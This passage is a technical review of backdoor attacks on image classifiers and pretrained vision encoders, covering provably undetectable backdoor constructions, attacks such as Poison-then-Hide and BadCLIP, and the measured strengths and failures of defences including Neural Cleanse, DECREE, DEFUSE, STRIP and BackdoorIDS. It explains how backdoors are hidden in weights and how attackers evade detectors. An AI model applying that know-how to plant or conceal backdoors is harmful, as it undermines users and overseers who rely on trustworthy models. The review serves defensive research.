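where $T=1$ means that the test flags the classifier. This difference is the test's advantage. A test that flags 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which excludes only tests that would take impossibly long on large models.

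The result of a test depends on what the tester can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A white-box tester also has every weight and the training data.

An attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier from black-box testers. Anyone can verify a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The classifier reads part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and a valid signature activates the backdoor. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Searching for one pattern that works on every image would also fail, because each input needs its own signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are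 easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist, and most of cryptography rests on the same assumption. However, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a white-box tester could easily discover the signature check in the weights.

The white-box proof covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers, where training sets only the output layer. In one version, an honest developer draws the hidden weights from the distribution $\mathcal N(0, I)$, which has the same spread in every direction. The attacker draws them from

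$$\mathcal N(0,\; I + \theta v v^{\top}),$$

which has a slightly larger spread, set by $\theta$, along a secret direction $v$ with few non-zero entries. Adding a multiple of $v$ to an input raises certain activations enough to change the answer. A tester who doesn't know $v$ must detect a faint stretch along one of an enormous number of possible directions. This problem is called sparse PCA detection, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it when the stretch is small enough. A second version relies on the hardness of lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In both versions the attacker can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

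Further training may not remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its weights. Users might notice that such an encoder wasn't learning if they tried to fine-tune it, but not if they kept it frozen.

### What the theory implies for pretrained encoders

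Researchers have since tried to extend the white-box result to realistic networks. One approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works, but it remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger property: backdoored and clean models are so statistically similar that unlimited computing power would not help a tester tell them apart.

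Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, present the attack closest to ordinary practice. The attacker takes a pretrained image classifier, leaves its encoder unchanged, hides a sparse signal in the weights of the fully connected layers that follow, and adds random noise to those weights. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored classifier from a harmless one with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection.

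On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the architecture. Accuracy on clean images was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below that of the original classifiers. Across tests that also included house numbers and traffic signs, three detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12.

Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with one whose weights have added noise, which ordinary training doesn't produce. A developer who has the original weights could also see that someone had changed them, even if no test could prove why. Their own attack alters only the output layer of a trained network, along a direction that already separates two classes. They report high success rates on everyday and biomedical images, and none of five defences removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture that the backdoor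 is undetectable but don't prove it.

Both attacks leave the encoder clean, so a developer who keeps the encoder and trains a new classifier removes the backdoor. These white-box proofs do not cover encoders altered by ordinary training, as in BadEncoder, BadVision or Poison-then-Hide, and a better detector might find those backdoors. The black-box result is more general and means that no amount of testing on inputs and outputs can certify a classifier from an untrusted supplier, whatever encoder it uses.

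The theory also assumes that the tester has no trusted copy of the model. If a hospital suspects tampering with its download of a well-known encoder, it can compare the file's checksum with one from the developer. This would reveal a substitution without searching for a trigger, but it would not help if the developer had planted the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove one when the true answers follow a known kind of pattern, such as a linear function of the input.

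Suppose a user wants the answer for an input $x^*$ but doesn't trust the model there. The user instead queries the model at two random points that lie on a straight line with $x^*$. If they are at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ on the same side of $x^*$ and the model returns $f_1$ and $f_2$, the estimate for $x^*$ is

$$\hat f(x^*) = \frac{r_2 f_1 - r_1 f_2}{r_2 - r_1}.$$

With distances 1 and 2 and answers 0.6 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.3. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The model has passed an accuracy test, so it gives good answers at most such points, and the attacker can't predict which ones the user will choose. The user repeats the procedure and takes the median, which discards the occasional corrupted answer. The procedure requires neither the model's weights nor labelled data.

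Images don't meet the conditions for this method. Whether a tile shows a tumour isn't close to a linear function of its pixels, and the paper's other proofs cover only polynomials and a class of simple functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method can also amplify small errors. If both answers are off by up to $e$, the estimate can be off by $e(r_1+r_2)/(r_2-r_1)$, or $3e$ in the example. When inputs have many dimensions, the two distances are usually almost equal, so the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

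Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, has weaker data requirements. The 2022 paper shows that it neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or make the model give wrong answers on every input close to a chosen one.

### Neural Cleanse

Most inspection methods look for traces of known attacks. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 backdoor detector for classifiers, assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a classifier label arbitrary images "speed limit" normally requires a large change to the images, but a small sticker is enough if it is the trigger.

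The defender takes a set of clean images and a possible target class $t$, and searches for a mask $m$, which selects the pixels to change, and a pattern $p$ to put there. The changed image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_x\, \ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1,$$

so it looks for the smallest mask that makes the model $f$ answer $t$ for almost every image. The defender repeats the search for each class and compares the mask sizes $s_t$. With $M$ for their median, the anomaly score is

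$$A_t = \frac{M - s_t}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_k |s_k - M|}.$$

The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. An unusually small mask gives a class a high score, and the detector then flags that class.

The table gives an invented example with seven classes, six clean ones and the attacker's target. The mask sizes are in pixels.

| Trigger | Masks for the six clean classes | Mask for the target | Score of the target |
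|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75 | 12 | 6.1 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75 | 63 | 0.5 |

In the first row the median is 66 and the median distance from it is 6, so the target's score is 54 divided by 8.9, or about 6.1. In the second row the target doesn't stand out, and the clean class with a mask of 60 looks more suspicious than the target does, with a score of 1.0.

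The score also fails when there are only two classes, as in tumour detection. Both masks are then equally far from the median, so the smaller one always scores 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, regardless of its size. A pathology developer would have to judge the mask's absolute size or compare it with masks from models known to be clean.

### DECREE

An encoder without a classifier has no classes to test, so DECREE (2023) searches for a small pattern that gives all images almost the same embedding, as BadEncoder's trigger does. The defender needs the encoder's weights and some clean images, but no labels.

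The search keeps the average similarity between the embeddings of changed images close to 1 while shrinking the mask. The result is the share of the image that the mask covers,

$$P = \frac{\|m\|_1}{HW},$$

for an image of height $H$ and width $W$. In the version that Jin and colleagues used to test Poison-then-Hide, the detector flags an encoder if $P$ is below 0.1. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this corresponds to a square about 70 pixels wide. A trigger patch 50 pixels wide covers 5% of the image, so DECREE should flag the encoder if the search finds the patch.

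### Why some triggers escape both searches

Neural Cleanse and DECREE both treat a small mask as the sign of a backdoor. But a trigger made of faint noise, a reflection or a change in stain can cover every pixel, so mask size does not distinguish it from a pattern that would also work on a clean model. Newer methods search for changes in the model's internal features as well as in the image's pixels. But two of these methods, FeatureRE and UNICORN, were among the three detectors that performed close to chance in tests by Choudhary and colleagues.

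Some attackers also train the encoder to evade trigger inversion, as in BadVision and the distribution-preserving attack by Tao and colleagues.

Neither search can find a dormant backdoor in the released model, so the defender would have to fine-tune a copy first and inspect that.

### Methods that try to repair the model

Some repair methods don't require a successful search. Fine-tuning on clean, labelled images is the simplest, but it worked against only some of the attacks in the earlier experiments.

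Fine-Pruning assumes that the neurons responsible for the backdoor are inactive when the trigger is absent. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the least active channels and fine-tunes the rest to recover accuracy. Only the fine-tuning requires labels. The method works poorly if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the task, because removing them also reduces the model's accuracy on clean images.

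MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to imitate a clean one on clean images. It compares the two encoders' final embeddings and several of their inner layers, giving more weight to the layers that share the most information with the final embedding. It requires no labels, but the user must have a trusted reference encoder. If the reference encoder is as good as the suspect one, the user could use the reference instead, so MIMIC makes most sense when the only trusted encoder is weaker.

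SSL-Cleanse adapts Neural Cleanse to encoders trained without labels. It groups images with similar embeddings and treats each group as a class. For each group, it then searches for a small trigger that moves other images into that group. If it finds one, it trains the encoder to give images with this trigger the same embeddings as their clean versions. A user needs unlabelled clean images. The search depends on triggers being unusually small, so spread-out and dormant triggers should cause the same problems as they do for Neural Cleanse.

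MARTINI also reconstructs likely triggers, then retrains the model on correctly labelled images that contain them. This is meant to make the model insensitive to the real trigger even if the reconstruction isn't exact. The method requires labelled images and a reconstruction close enough to the real trigger.

### Seven defences against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested five of these methods (Neural Cleanse, DECREE, Fine-Pruning, MIMIC and MARTINI), along with DeDe, which screens inputs, and CLIP-Inspector, which detects backdoors in CLIP models and repairs them. The task was again to classify aerial photographs, with "parking lot" as the target class. Most tests used ResNet-50. Without a defence, the attack on this model succeeds 87.05% of the time after the user fine-tunes it.

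Neither Neural Cleanse nor DECREE flagged any of the five released encoders, in which the backdoor was still dormant. After fine-tuning, when the backdoor was active, DECREE still flagged none. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five models, but the attacker's target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious, so the detection was probably a coincidence. Neither method flagged any of ten clean models. With only five models, zero detections is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 45%.

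The table shows the repair methods. Its last two columns give results after another round of ordinary training on clean images, which a user would need either to adapt the encoder to the task or to regain lost accuracy.

| Defence | Attack success after the defence | Accuracy after the defence | Attack success after clean training | Accuracy after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, released encoder | 0.16% | 3.15% | 60.46% | 92.22% |
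| Fine-Pruning, fine-tuned model | 20.13% | 61.69% | 47.63% | 92.38% |
| MIMIC, released encoder, clean reference | 0.33% | Not reported | 19.93% | Not reported |
| MIMIC, released encoder, pruned reference | 3.80% | Not reported | 47.49% | Not reported |
| MIMIC, fine-tuned model, clean reference | 0.33% | Not reported | 6.70% | Not reported |
| MIMIC, fine-tuned model, pruned reference | 2.89% | Not reported | 25.06% | Not reported |
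| MARTINI | 99.85% | 61.97% | 81.50% | 91.83% |

Accuracy is low in the first row because the released encoder had not yet been trained on the user's task. Even before pruning, its accuracy was only 2.09%. In the second row, pruning reduced accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%, and the training that restored it also restored much of the backdoor.

MIMIC appears almost perfect when tested immediately after the repair, with every attack success rate below 4%. Subsequent training on clean data raised the rate in all four cases. With a clean reference and an already fine-tuned model, it rose only to 6.70%, plus or minus 5.48 points. Random guessing among 45 classes would give 2.2%, so this result is compatible with complete removal. MIMIC was much less effective when a pruned reference stood in for a clean encoder.

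MARTINI reduced accuracy by 30 points without weakening the backdoor. Jin and colleagues describe the tested model as fine-tuned, but its initial accuracy (92.21%) and attack success rate (99.51%) are identical to those they report for the encoder before they concealed the backdoor, so it is unclear which version was tested.

DeDe reconstructs each image from its embedding and rejects the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. On ResNet-50, it reduced the attack's success rate from 87.05% to 17.68%, but accepted only 21.19% of clean images. Of the triggered images it accepted, 95.56% still produced the target answer, which implies that it accepted about 18.5% of all triggered images. The filter therefore hardly distinguished triggered images from clean ones. On CLIP models, it accepted about 11% of each.

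The exception was CLIP-Inspector, a method designed for CLIP models with learned prompts, the kind that BAPLe attacks. It uses images unrelated to the task to search for a trigger, then repairs the model with what it finds. After Jin and colleagues adapted it to fully fine-tuned models, it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. The repaired models classified 95.07% of ordinary images correctly, and the attack success rate was 2.15%, the level of random guessing.

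CLIP-Inspector doesn't work on ResNet-50 or DINOv2, so it can't protect most of the encoders in these experiments. Jin and colleagues give no results for clean CLIP models, so its false-alarm rate in this setting is unknown. They also give no results for repaired models after further training. The backdoor returned after Fine-Pruning and MIMIC, so a user should test whether further training brings it back in a repaired model.

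### DEFUSE

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) leaves a suspect encoder unchanged and screens each image during use, so defenders can't use it to certify an encoder in advance. But they do have to prepare it for one particular encoder before deployment. Chen and Gui also worked on Noisy Alignment.

The defender trains a public image generator to reconstruct images from the suspect encoder's embeddings. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the result should show a dog, though not the same one in every detail. If a trigger has moved the embedding to "banana", the generator produces a banana or something meaningless. A trusted reference encoder $\phi$ then compares the original image with the reconstruction. With $f$ for the suspect encoder and $G$ for the generator, the score is

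$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\big),$$

and the method rejects images with a low score. The comparison uses embeddings because two pictures of the same subject can differ in almost every pixel. DeDe compares pixels, and Chen and colleagues blame this for its poor results on images larger than those in its original tests.

DEFUSE needs the suspect encoder's embeddings, some ordinary images, a generator (SDXL in the main tests) and a reference encoder (DINOv2). It requires no labels, weights or knowledge of the trigger. The table shows its results on ImageNet photographs. The overall score combines the share of triggered images the method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

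| Attack | Triggered images found | Clean images wrongly rejected | Overall score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 85.2% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 23% | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 98.0% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 17% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Distribution-preserving attack | 80.2% | 14% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
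| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 19% | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Chen and colleagues don't state the share of clean images that DEFUSE rejects. The third column estimates it from their other figures, assuming that half the test images contained a trigger. This seems likely because the weakest methods score near 0.5. At these rates, DEFUSE would wrongly reject between 800 and 2,300 tiles of a clean 10,000-tile slide. A driving system that discarded every fifth camera frame would have a similar problem. The defender could set a stricter threshold for alarms, but DEFUSE would then miss more triggered images.

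The comparison is also unfair to DECREE, which scored 0.48 against BadEncoder, because DECREE is a method for detecting backdoored encoders and the test used it to sort individual images.

DEFUSE remained fairly effective against an attacker who knows about it. When the attacker added noise to make reconstructions look more like the originals, DEFUSE's score for separating clean from triggered images fell to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding random noise to the images brought the score back up to 0.90. Putting up to 30,000 triggered images into the generator's training data, about 3% of the total, had little effect.

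The generator can also replace a suspicious image instead of rejecting it. Replacing images reduced the success rate of the attack by Carlini and Terzis from 95.2% to 8.0%, but the model then classified only 22.0% of the images correctly. When an image may show a tumour or a pedestrian, rejecting it and alerting a person would be safer.

None of the seven attacks uses a dormant backdoor. DEFUSE might detect such a backdoor once it becomes active, if the trigger moves the embedding far enough, but the defender would have to retrain the generator on the fine-tuned encoder's embeddings. It is also unclear how well DEFUSE would work on tissue images, because SDXL and DINOv2 learned mainly from everyday images. Speed could also limit its use, since it performed best with about 20 generation steps per image, which comes to about 1.4 million steps for a slide with 70,121 tiles.

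### Choosing a method and repeating the check

The table combines these results with those of earlier experiments. "Stopped" includes attacks that a method detected.

| Method | What the user needs | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Classifier weights, several classes, clean images | Small patches in classifiers | Poison-then-Hide, sparse signals in the classifier, many spread-out triggers |
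| DECREE | Encoder weights, unlabelled clean images | Small triggers that collapse embeddings, as in BadEncoder | Poison-then-Hide |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, labelled clean images | Football trigger in a driving model, Latent; BADSEG in part | BadVSFM, BadVision, Poison-then-Hide |
| Fine-Pruning | Weights, clean images, labels for retraining | None completely; Poison-then-Hide in part | Poison-then-Hide after retraining, the attack by Eggen and colleagues |
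| MIMIC | Weights, clean images, trusted encoder | Poison-then-Hide almost completely, in one of four tests | Poison-then-Hide in the other three |
| SSL-Cleanse | Encoder weights, unlabelled clean images | Designed for small triggers | Not tested on Poison-then-Hide |
| MARTINI | Weights, labelled clean images | None in the test above | Poison-then-Hide |
| CLIP-Inspector | CLIP weights, unrelated images | Poison-then-Hide on CLIP | Does not apply to other encoders |
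| DEFUSE | Embeddings, image generator, trusted encoder | Most triggered images in seven attacks | 2% to 25% of triggered images; dormant backdoors not tested |

A check applies only to the weights that were tested. If the encoder stays frozen, the result of its check remains valid, but the classifier, prompt or slide aggregator used with it needs a separate check because an attacker can plant a backdoor there too. After full fine-tuning or LoRA, the adapted model needs a new check, even if the original passed and all the new training data were clean. A repaired model also needs a new check if the user trains it further. One encoder repaired with Fine-Pruning had an attack success rate of 0.16% right after the repair and 60.46% after the user trained it.

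## Tests of methods that screen inputs during use

A user who can't inspect an encoder's training can still monitor its response to each image. An attacker has to show the trigger to use the backdoor, and the encoder then responds abnormally. A screening method looks for this response and raises an alarm when it finds one. The user doesn't need to guess the trigger in advance, and screening may also catch a dormant backdoor once fine-tuning has activated it. But the method has to run on every image for as long as the product is in use, so the computation and false alarms add up.

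### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends copies of the incoming image with randomly chosen images and tests whether the model's answer stays the same. In the paper's example, a classifier gives several different answers for blended copies of a handwritten 8. When the 8 carries the trigger, the answer is 7 every time, because the trigger outweighs everything else in the image.

STRIP measures this with entropy. If $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ for the $n$th of $N$ blended copies, the average entropy is

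$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{nk}\log_2 p_{nk}.$$

The entropy is 0 if the model assigns all probability to one class for every copy, and 1 if it always splits the probability equally between two classes. STRIP flags the input when the entropy is unusually low.

STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall when its threshold was set to wrongly reject 1% of clean ones. Gao and colleagues report no errors of either kind on German traffic signs. The method needs only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images. Large triggers are no harder to detect than small ones.

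STRIP needs a classifier, so it can't screen a bare encoder. It also works only if the trigger is effective on almost any image and survives blending. The signature backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues would not survive, because blending would make the signature invalid. In the segmentation experiments, STRIP failed against both BadVSFM and BADSEG.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the model to evade it. Gao and colleagues considered an attacker who gives blended images random labels during training, and reported that STRIP still worked. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that such training leaves abnormally high entropy, which is itself suspicious. The paper's attack instead matches the entropy of triggered images to that of clean ones, so no threshold can separate them.

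### DeDe

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) works directly on an encoder. It trains a decoder to rebuild images from their embeddings. As in DEFUSE, a mismatch between the original and the rebuilt image suggests a trigger.

An embedding contains too little detail to rebuild an image exactly, so the decoder also sees a few small pieces of the original. During training it sees about 10% of the image, which helps it with colour and background. During screening it sees only about 1%, which forces it to rely on the embedding. With $R$ for the decoder and $x_{\text{vis}}$ for the visible pieces, the score is

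$$\ell(x) = \|x - R(E(x), x_{\text{vis}})\|^2,$$

and a large error raises an alarm. The training images need no labels, and up to 1% of them may contain the trigger. In one case, training took 71 minutes on a single graphics card.

Across five attacks, DeDe found 85% to 100% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 0% to 15% of clean ones. When its decoder was trained on an unrelated set of photographs, DeDe did much worse against BadCLIP, an attack on image-text models, finding 72% of triggered images and wrongly flagging 28% of clean ones. In nearly every test with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, the share of triggered images missed equals the share of clean images wrongly flagged. This suggests that Hou and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing which images had triggers, something a user can't do.

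They also used DeDe to filter the images for a traffic-sign classifier. It reduced the success rates of four attacks from 92–99% to less than 5%, but BadCLIP still succeeded 31% of the time. In later tests by other researchers, DeDe hardly separated clean from triggered images in the Poison-then-Hide experiment and did poorly in the tests of BackdoorIDS.

### BackdoorIDS

*BackdoorIDS* (March 2026) needs no training or extra images. It divides the input image into 256 squares and hides them one by one in random order until three quarters of the image is hidden, and the encoder embeds every version. The embedding of a clean image should change gradually, while that of a triggered image should barely change until enough of the trigger is hidden to stop it working, then jump.

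To find the jump, the method takes the average distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a constant, $s$:

$$\text{radius} = s \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j \le 5}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big).$$

It then groups embeddings that are linked by a chain of neighbours within this radius, and raises an alarm if there is more than one group. Suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.002 apart on average and $s$ is 50. The radius is then 0.1, so a jump of 0.6 splits the sequence into two groups.

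The table shows the share of triggered images detected and the share of clean images wrongly flagged. PatchProcessing, an older method related to STRIP, removes or shuffles pieces of the image and checks whether the predicted label changes.

| Attack and test images | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, house numbers | 84% / 23% | 89% / 19% | 96% / 17% |
| Distribution-preserving attack, traffic signs | 75% / 25% | 70% / 21% | 83% / 19% |
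| BadCLIP on ResNet-50, ImageNet | 63% / 32% | 70% / 25% | 93% / 28% |
| BadCLIP on a vision transformer, ImageNet | 83% / 27% | 55% / 28% | 96% / 26% |
| BadVision on LLaVA, everyday photographs | 41% / 28% | 7% / 30% | 97% / 24% |

BackdoorIDS found the most triggered images in every test, but in most tests it also flagged about a fifth to a quarter of clean images. In the BadVision test, DeDe flagged clean images more often than triggered ones, so a flagged image would be more likely to be clean than an unflagged one.

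On traffic signs, about half of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed did not activate the backdoor, so the attack's success rate after screening was only 7.6%. False alarms did more damage, reducing accuracy on ordinary signs from 75% to 56% if a rejected sign counts as an error. The study's own counts of accepted and rejected signs imply a smaller drop, from 77% to 64%.

Larger squares reduce the false alarms. With 64 squares instead of 256, BackdoorIDS wrongly flagged 7% of clean images in the BadCLIP test on a vision transformer, and still found 86% of triggered ones. In the same test, detection collapsed when images were compressed to a JPEG quality below 40 out of 100. The study doesn't test an attacker who trains the encoder so that the trigger's effect fades gradually as more of the image disappears.

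### The Platonic Representation Defense

Encoders trained by different organisations on different data still tend to agree on which images are alike. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this agreement grows as models improve, because they all learn about the same world. *The Platonic Defense* (June 2026), by Tuo Chen, Minjing Dong and colleagues, uses this agreement to screen images. If a suspect encoder normally agrees with several trusted encoders, a sudden disagreement about an image may be a sign of tampering.

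The embeddings can't be compared number by number, because each encoder has its own way of arranging them. A small network therefore learns to translate them into a common form. Let $z$ be the suspect encoder's embedding, $r_1, \dots, r_K$ the trusted encoders' embeddings of the same image, and $h$ and $h_k$ their translated versions. The energy is

$$E(z, r_1, \dots, r_K) = -\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h, h_k) - \beta,$$

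where training sets the constants $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$. Agreement gives a low energy and disagreement a high one. If $\alpha$ is 10, $\beta$ is −1 and the average similarity is 0.8, the energy is −7. If the similarity falls to 0.1, the energy rises to 0.

Training uses only clean images. The network learns to distinguish between matched sets, in which all embeddings come from one image, and mismatched sets, in which some come from another. The defender needs the suspect encoder's embeddings but not its weights, its training data or any labels.

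The energy has two uses. For detection, the system raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. For purification, the system tries to repair the embedding. A second version of the network receives a clean embedding with random noise added, along with the trusted embeddings, and learns to recover the original. If $\tilde z$ is the noisy embedding, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\hat D$ the network's estimate of the clean version, then

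$$\frac{\hat D(\tilde z, r_1, \dots, r_K, \sigma) - \tilde z}{\sigma^2}$$

points towards embeddings that fit the trusted ones better. By following this direction in small steps, the system replaces a triggered embedding with one that suits the image.

### Detection and purification results

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows average AUCs. Decomp, Beatrix and DetectCLIP are earlier detectors.

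| Method | Seven backdoors in image encoders | Two backdoors in image-text encoders | Five adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platonic | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Decomp | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Beatrix | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| DetectCLIP | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| DeDe | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The Platonic method is the only detector that does reasonably well in all three columns, though it isn't the best in any of them. A user who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect might therefore prefer it.

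The study reports no false-positive rates, and a detector with an AUC of 0.94 can still miss many triggered images when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores of clean and triggered images were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images would flag only about 45% of triggered images at that AUC, compared with about 83% at an AUC of 0.99.

Purification gave stronger results. For the seven backdoors in image encoders, it cut the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly. Noisy Alignment was the hardest to remove, with 18% of attacks still succeeding. Training one network for both detection and purification reduced that rate to 4%.

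Chen, Dong and colleagues tried to repair triggered embeddings by adjusting them until DeDe's decoder could rebuild the image better. This could remove the attacker's answer but not recover the right one. In the test on BadEncoder, accuracy on triggered images never exceeded 0.2%.

Like MIMIC, purification makes the most sense when the suspect encoder is better than the trusted ones at the user's task. But if it is better because it represents details that the trusted encoders don't, they can't restore those details after an attack.

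### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Chen, Dong and colleagues prove that the method works better the more the encoders have in common. Write $Z$ for the suspect embedding and $R$ for all the trusted ones. The ideal energy is

$$E^*(z,r) = -\log p(z \mid r) + \psi(r),$$

so it is high when $z$ is improbable given the trusted embeddings. The term $\psi(r)$ depends only on those and cancels out below.

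For matched sets, the average of $-\log p(z \mid r)$ is $H(Z \mid R)$, the uncertainty that remains about the suspect embedding once the trusted ones are known. For mismatched sets, the trusted embeddings give no help, so the average is at least $H(Z)$, the full uncertainty. The difference between these two quantities is the mutual information, $I(Z;R)$. Therefore

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{mismatched}} E^* - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{matched}} E^* \;\ge\; I(Z;R).$$

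A second result turns the gap into error rates. If $\gamma$ is the gap for the trained network and $\kappa$ describes how widely the energies vary, a threshold halfway between the averages keeps both missed mismatches and false alarms below

$$e^{-\gamma^2/(8\kappa^2)}.$$

Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% requires a gap about six times $\kappa$. The gaps in two of the experiments were about 3.2, so $\kappa$ would have to be 0.53 or less, but the study doesn't report its value. The study notes that a suitable $\kappa$ always exists if the energy has a fixed range, as it does here. But that $\kappa$ is half the range, and the gap can't exceed the range, so the guaranteed limit on the error rate is never below 61%.

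Both results concern randomly mismatched images. Applying them to backdoors assumes that a triggered embedding is as incompatible with the trusted embeddings as one from an unrelated picture. This is plausible when a trigger turns a panda into a banana, but much less certain when it changes one detail, such as the colour of a traffic light, because the rest of the embedding still matches the scene. The adversarial attacks give some evidence of this weakness. They also change the model's answer, but the AUC for one of them was only 0.53, close to guessing.

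The method also can't detect backdoors outside the encoder. It would miss a backdoor in a slide aggregator, as well as the main BadVLMDriver attack on LLaVA, which leaves the encoder clean.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Chen, Dong and colleagues also tested an attacker who can corrupt the trusted encoders. The trusted encoders in this experiment were DINOv2, SigLIP2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec. The table shows the attack success rate after purification.

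| Corrupted trusted encoders | SigLIP2 still clean | SigLIP2 among the corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| One | 0% | 25.7% |
| Two | 0–0.5% | 46.2–78.2% |
| Three | 3.9% | 67.9–96.0% |
| Four | – | 100% |

Which encoder the attacker corrupts matters more than how many. The attack succeeded more often with SigLIP2 alone corrupted than with the other three corrupted together. Additional trusted encoders therefore don't reliably outweigh a corrupted one, because the network may rely mostly on a single encoder. Accuracy on clean images dropped from 62.5% to 32.7% when only SigLIP2 was corrupted, which a user might notice.

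A more realistic attacker would leave the trusted encoders alone and train the suspect one to keep its energy low. The attacker could choose a target that resembles the true content, or a trigger that also fools clean encoders. The study tests neither strategy. The second is plausible, because the noise pattern that Wang and colleagues calculated for one pathology encoder also disrupted others.

### Road scenes and tissue

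None of the experiments on DeDe, BackdoorIDS or the Platonic method used tissue images. The tests closest to driving were those of DeDe and BackdoorIDS on small pictures of single traffic signs, not whole road scenes. The Platonic method was tested only on ImageNet.

This matters most for the Platonic method, because its guarantee depends on how much the encoders agree. General encoders may give similar embeddings to all tissue tiles. If a trusted encoder's embeddings are nearly identical across tiles, they barely help predict what the suspect encoder should produce, and the guaranteed gap shrinks towards zero.

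Encoders could also agree because of the wrong feature. De Jong and colleagues found that most pathology encoders group tiles more by hospital than by cancer type. Two such encoders might agree closely on where a tile came from, and a backdoor that changed only "tumour" to "healthy" would barely reduce their agreement. Trusted pathology encoders would probably work better than general ones, but a hospital should first measure how well they agree on tumours within its own slides.

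### False alarms per hour and per slide

A false-positive rate that looks low can still be too high for practical use. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. The next table applies several rates to an hour of driving and to a slide of 10,000 clean tiles, assuming the rates hold in both settings.

| Clean images wrongly flagged | False alarms per hour | False alarms per slide |
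|---|---|---|
| 25.8% (BackdoorIDS, BadCLIP on a vision transformer) | about 27,800 | about 2,580 |
| 17.4% (BackdoorIDS, BadEncoder) | about 18,800 | about 1,740 |
| 2.4% (DeDe, distribution-preserving attack) | about 2,590 | 240 |
| 1% (STRIP's chosen rate) | 1,080 | 100 |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 0.1 |

Most of these alarms would be false even during an attack. If a trigger is visible for two seconds in an hour of driving, it appears in 60 frames. A detector that finds 95% of those frames and has a 1% false-positive rate would raise 57 correct alarms and about 1,080 false ones, so only one alarm in 20 would be real.

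The published tests are also too small to confirm the rates a car would need. DeDe's best result was a false-positive rate of 0.0% on about 9,900 clean images. Even if it flagged none of them, the true rate could be about 0.03%, or 32 false alarms an hour.

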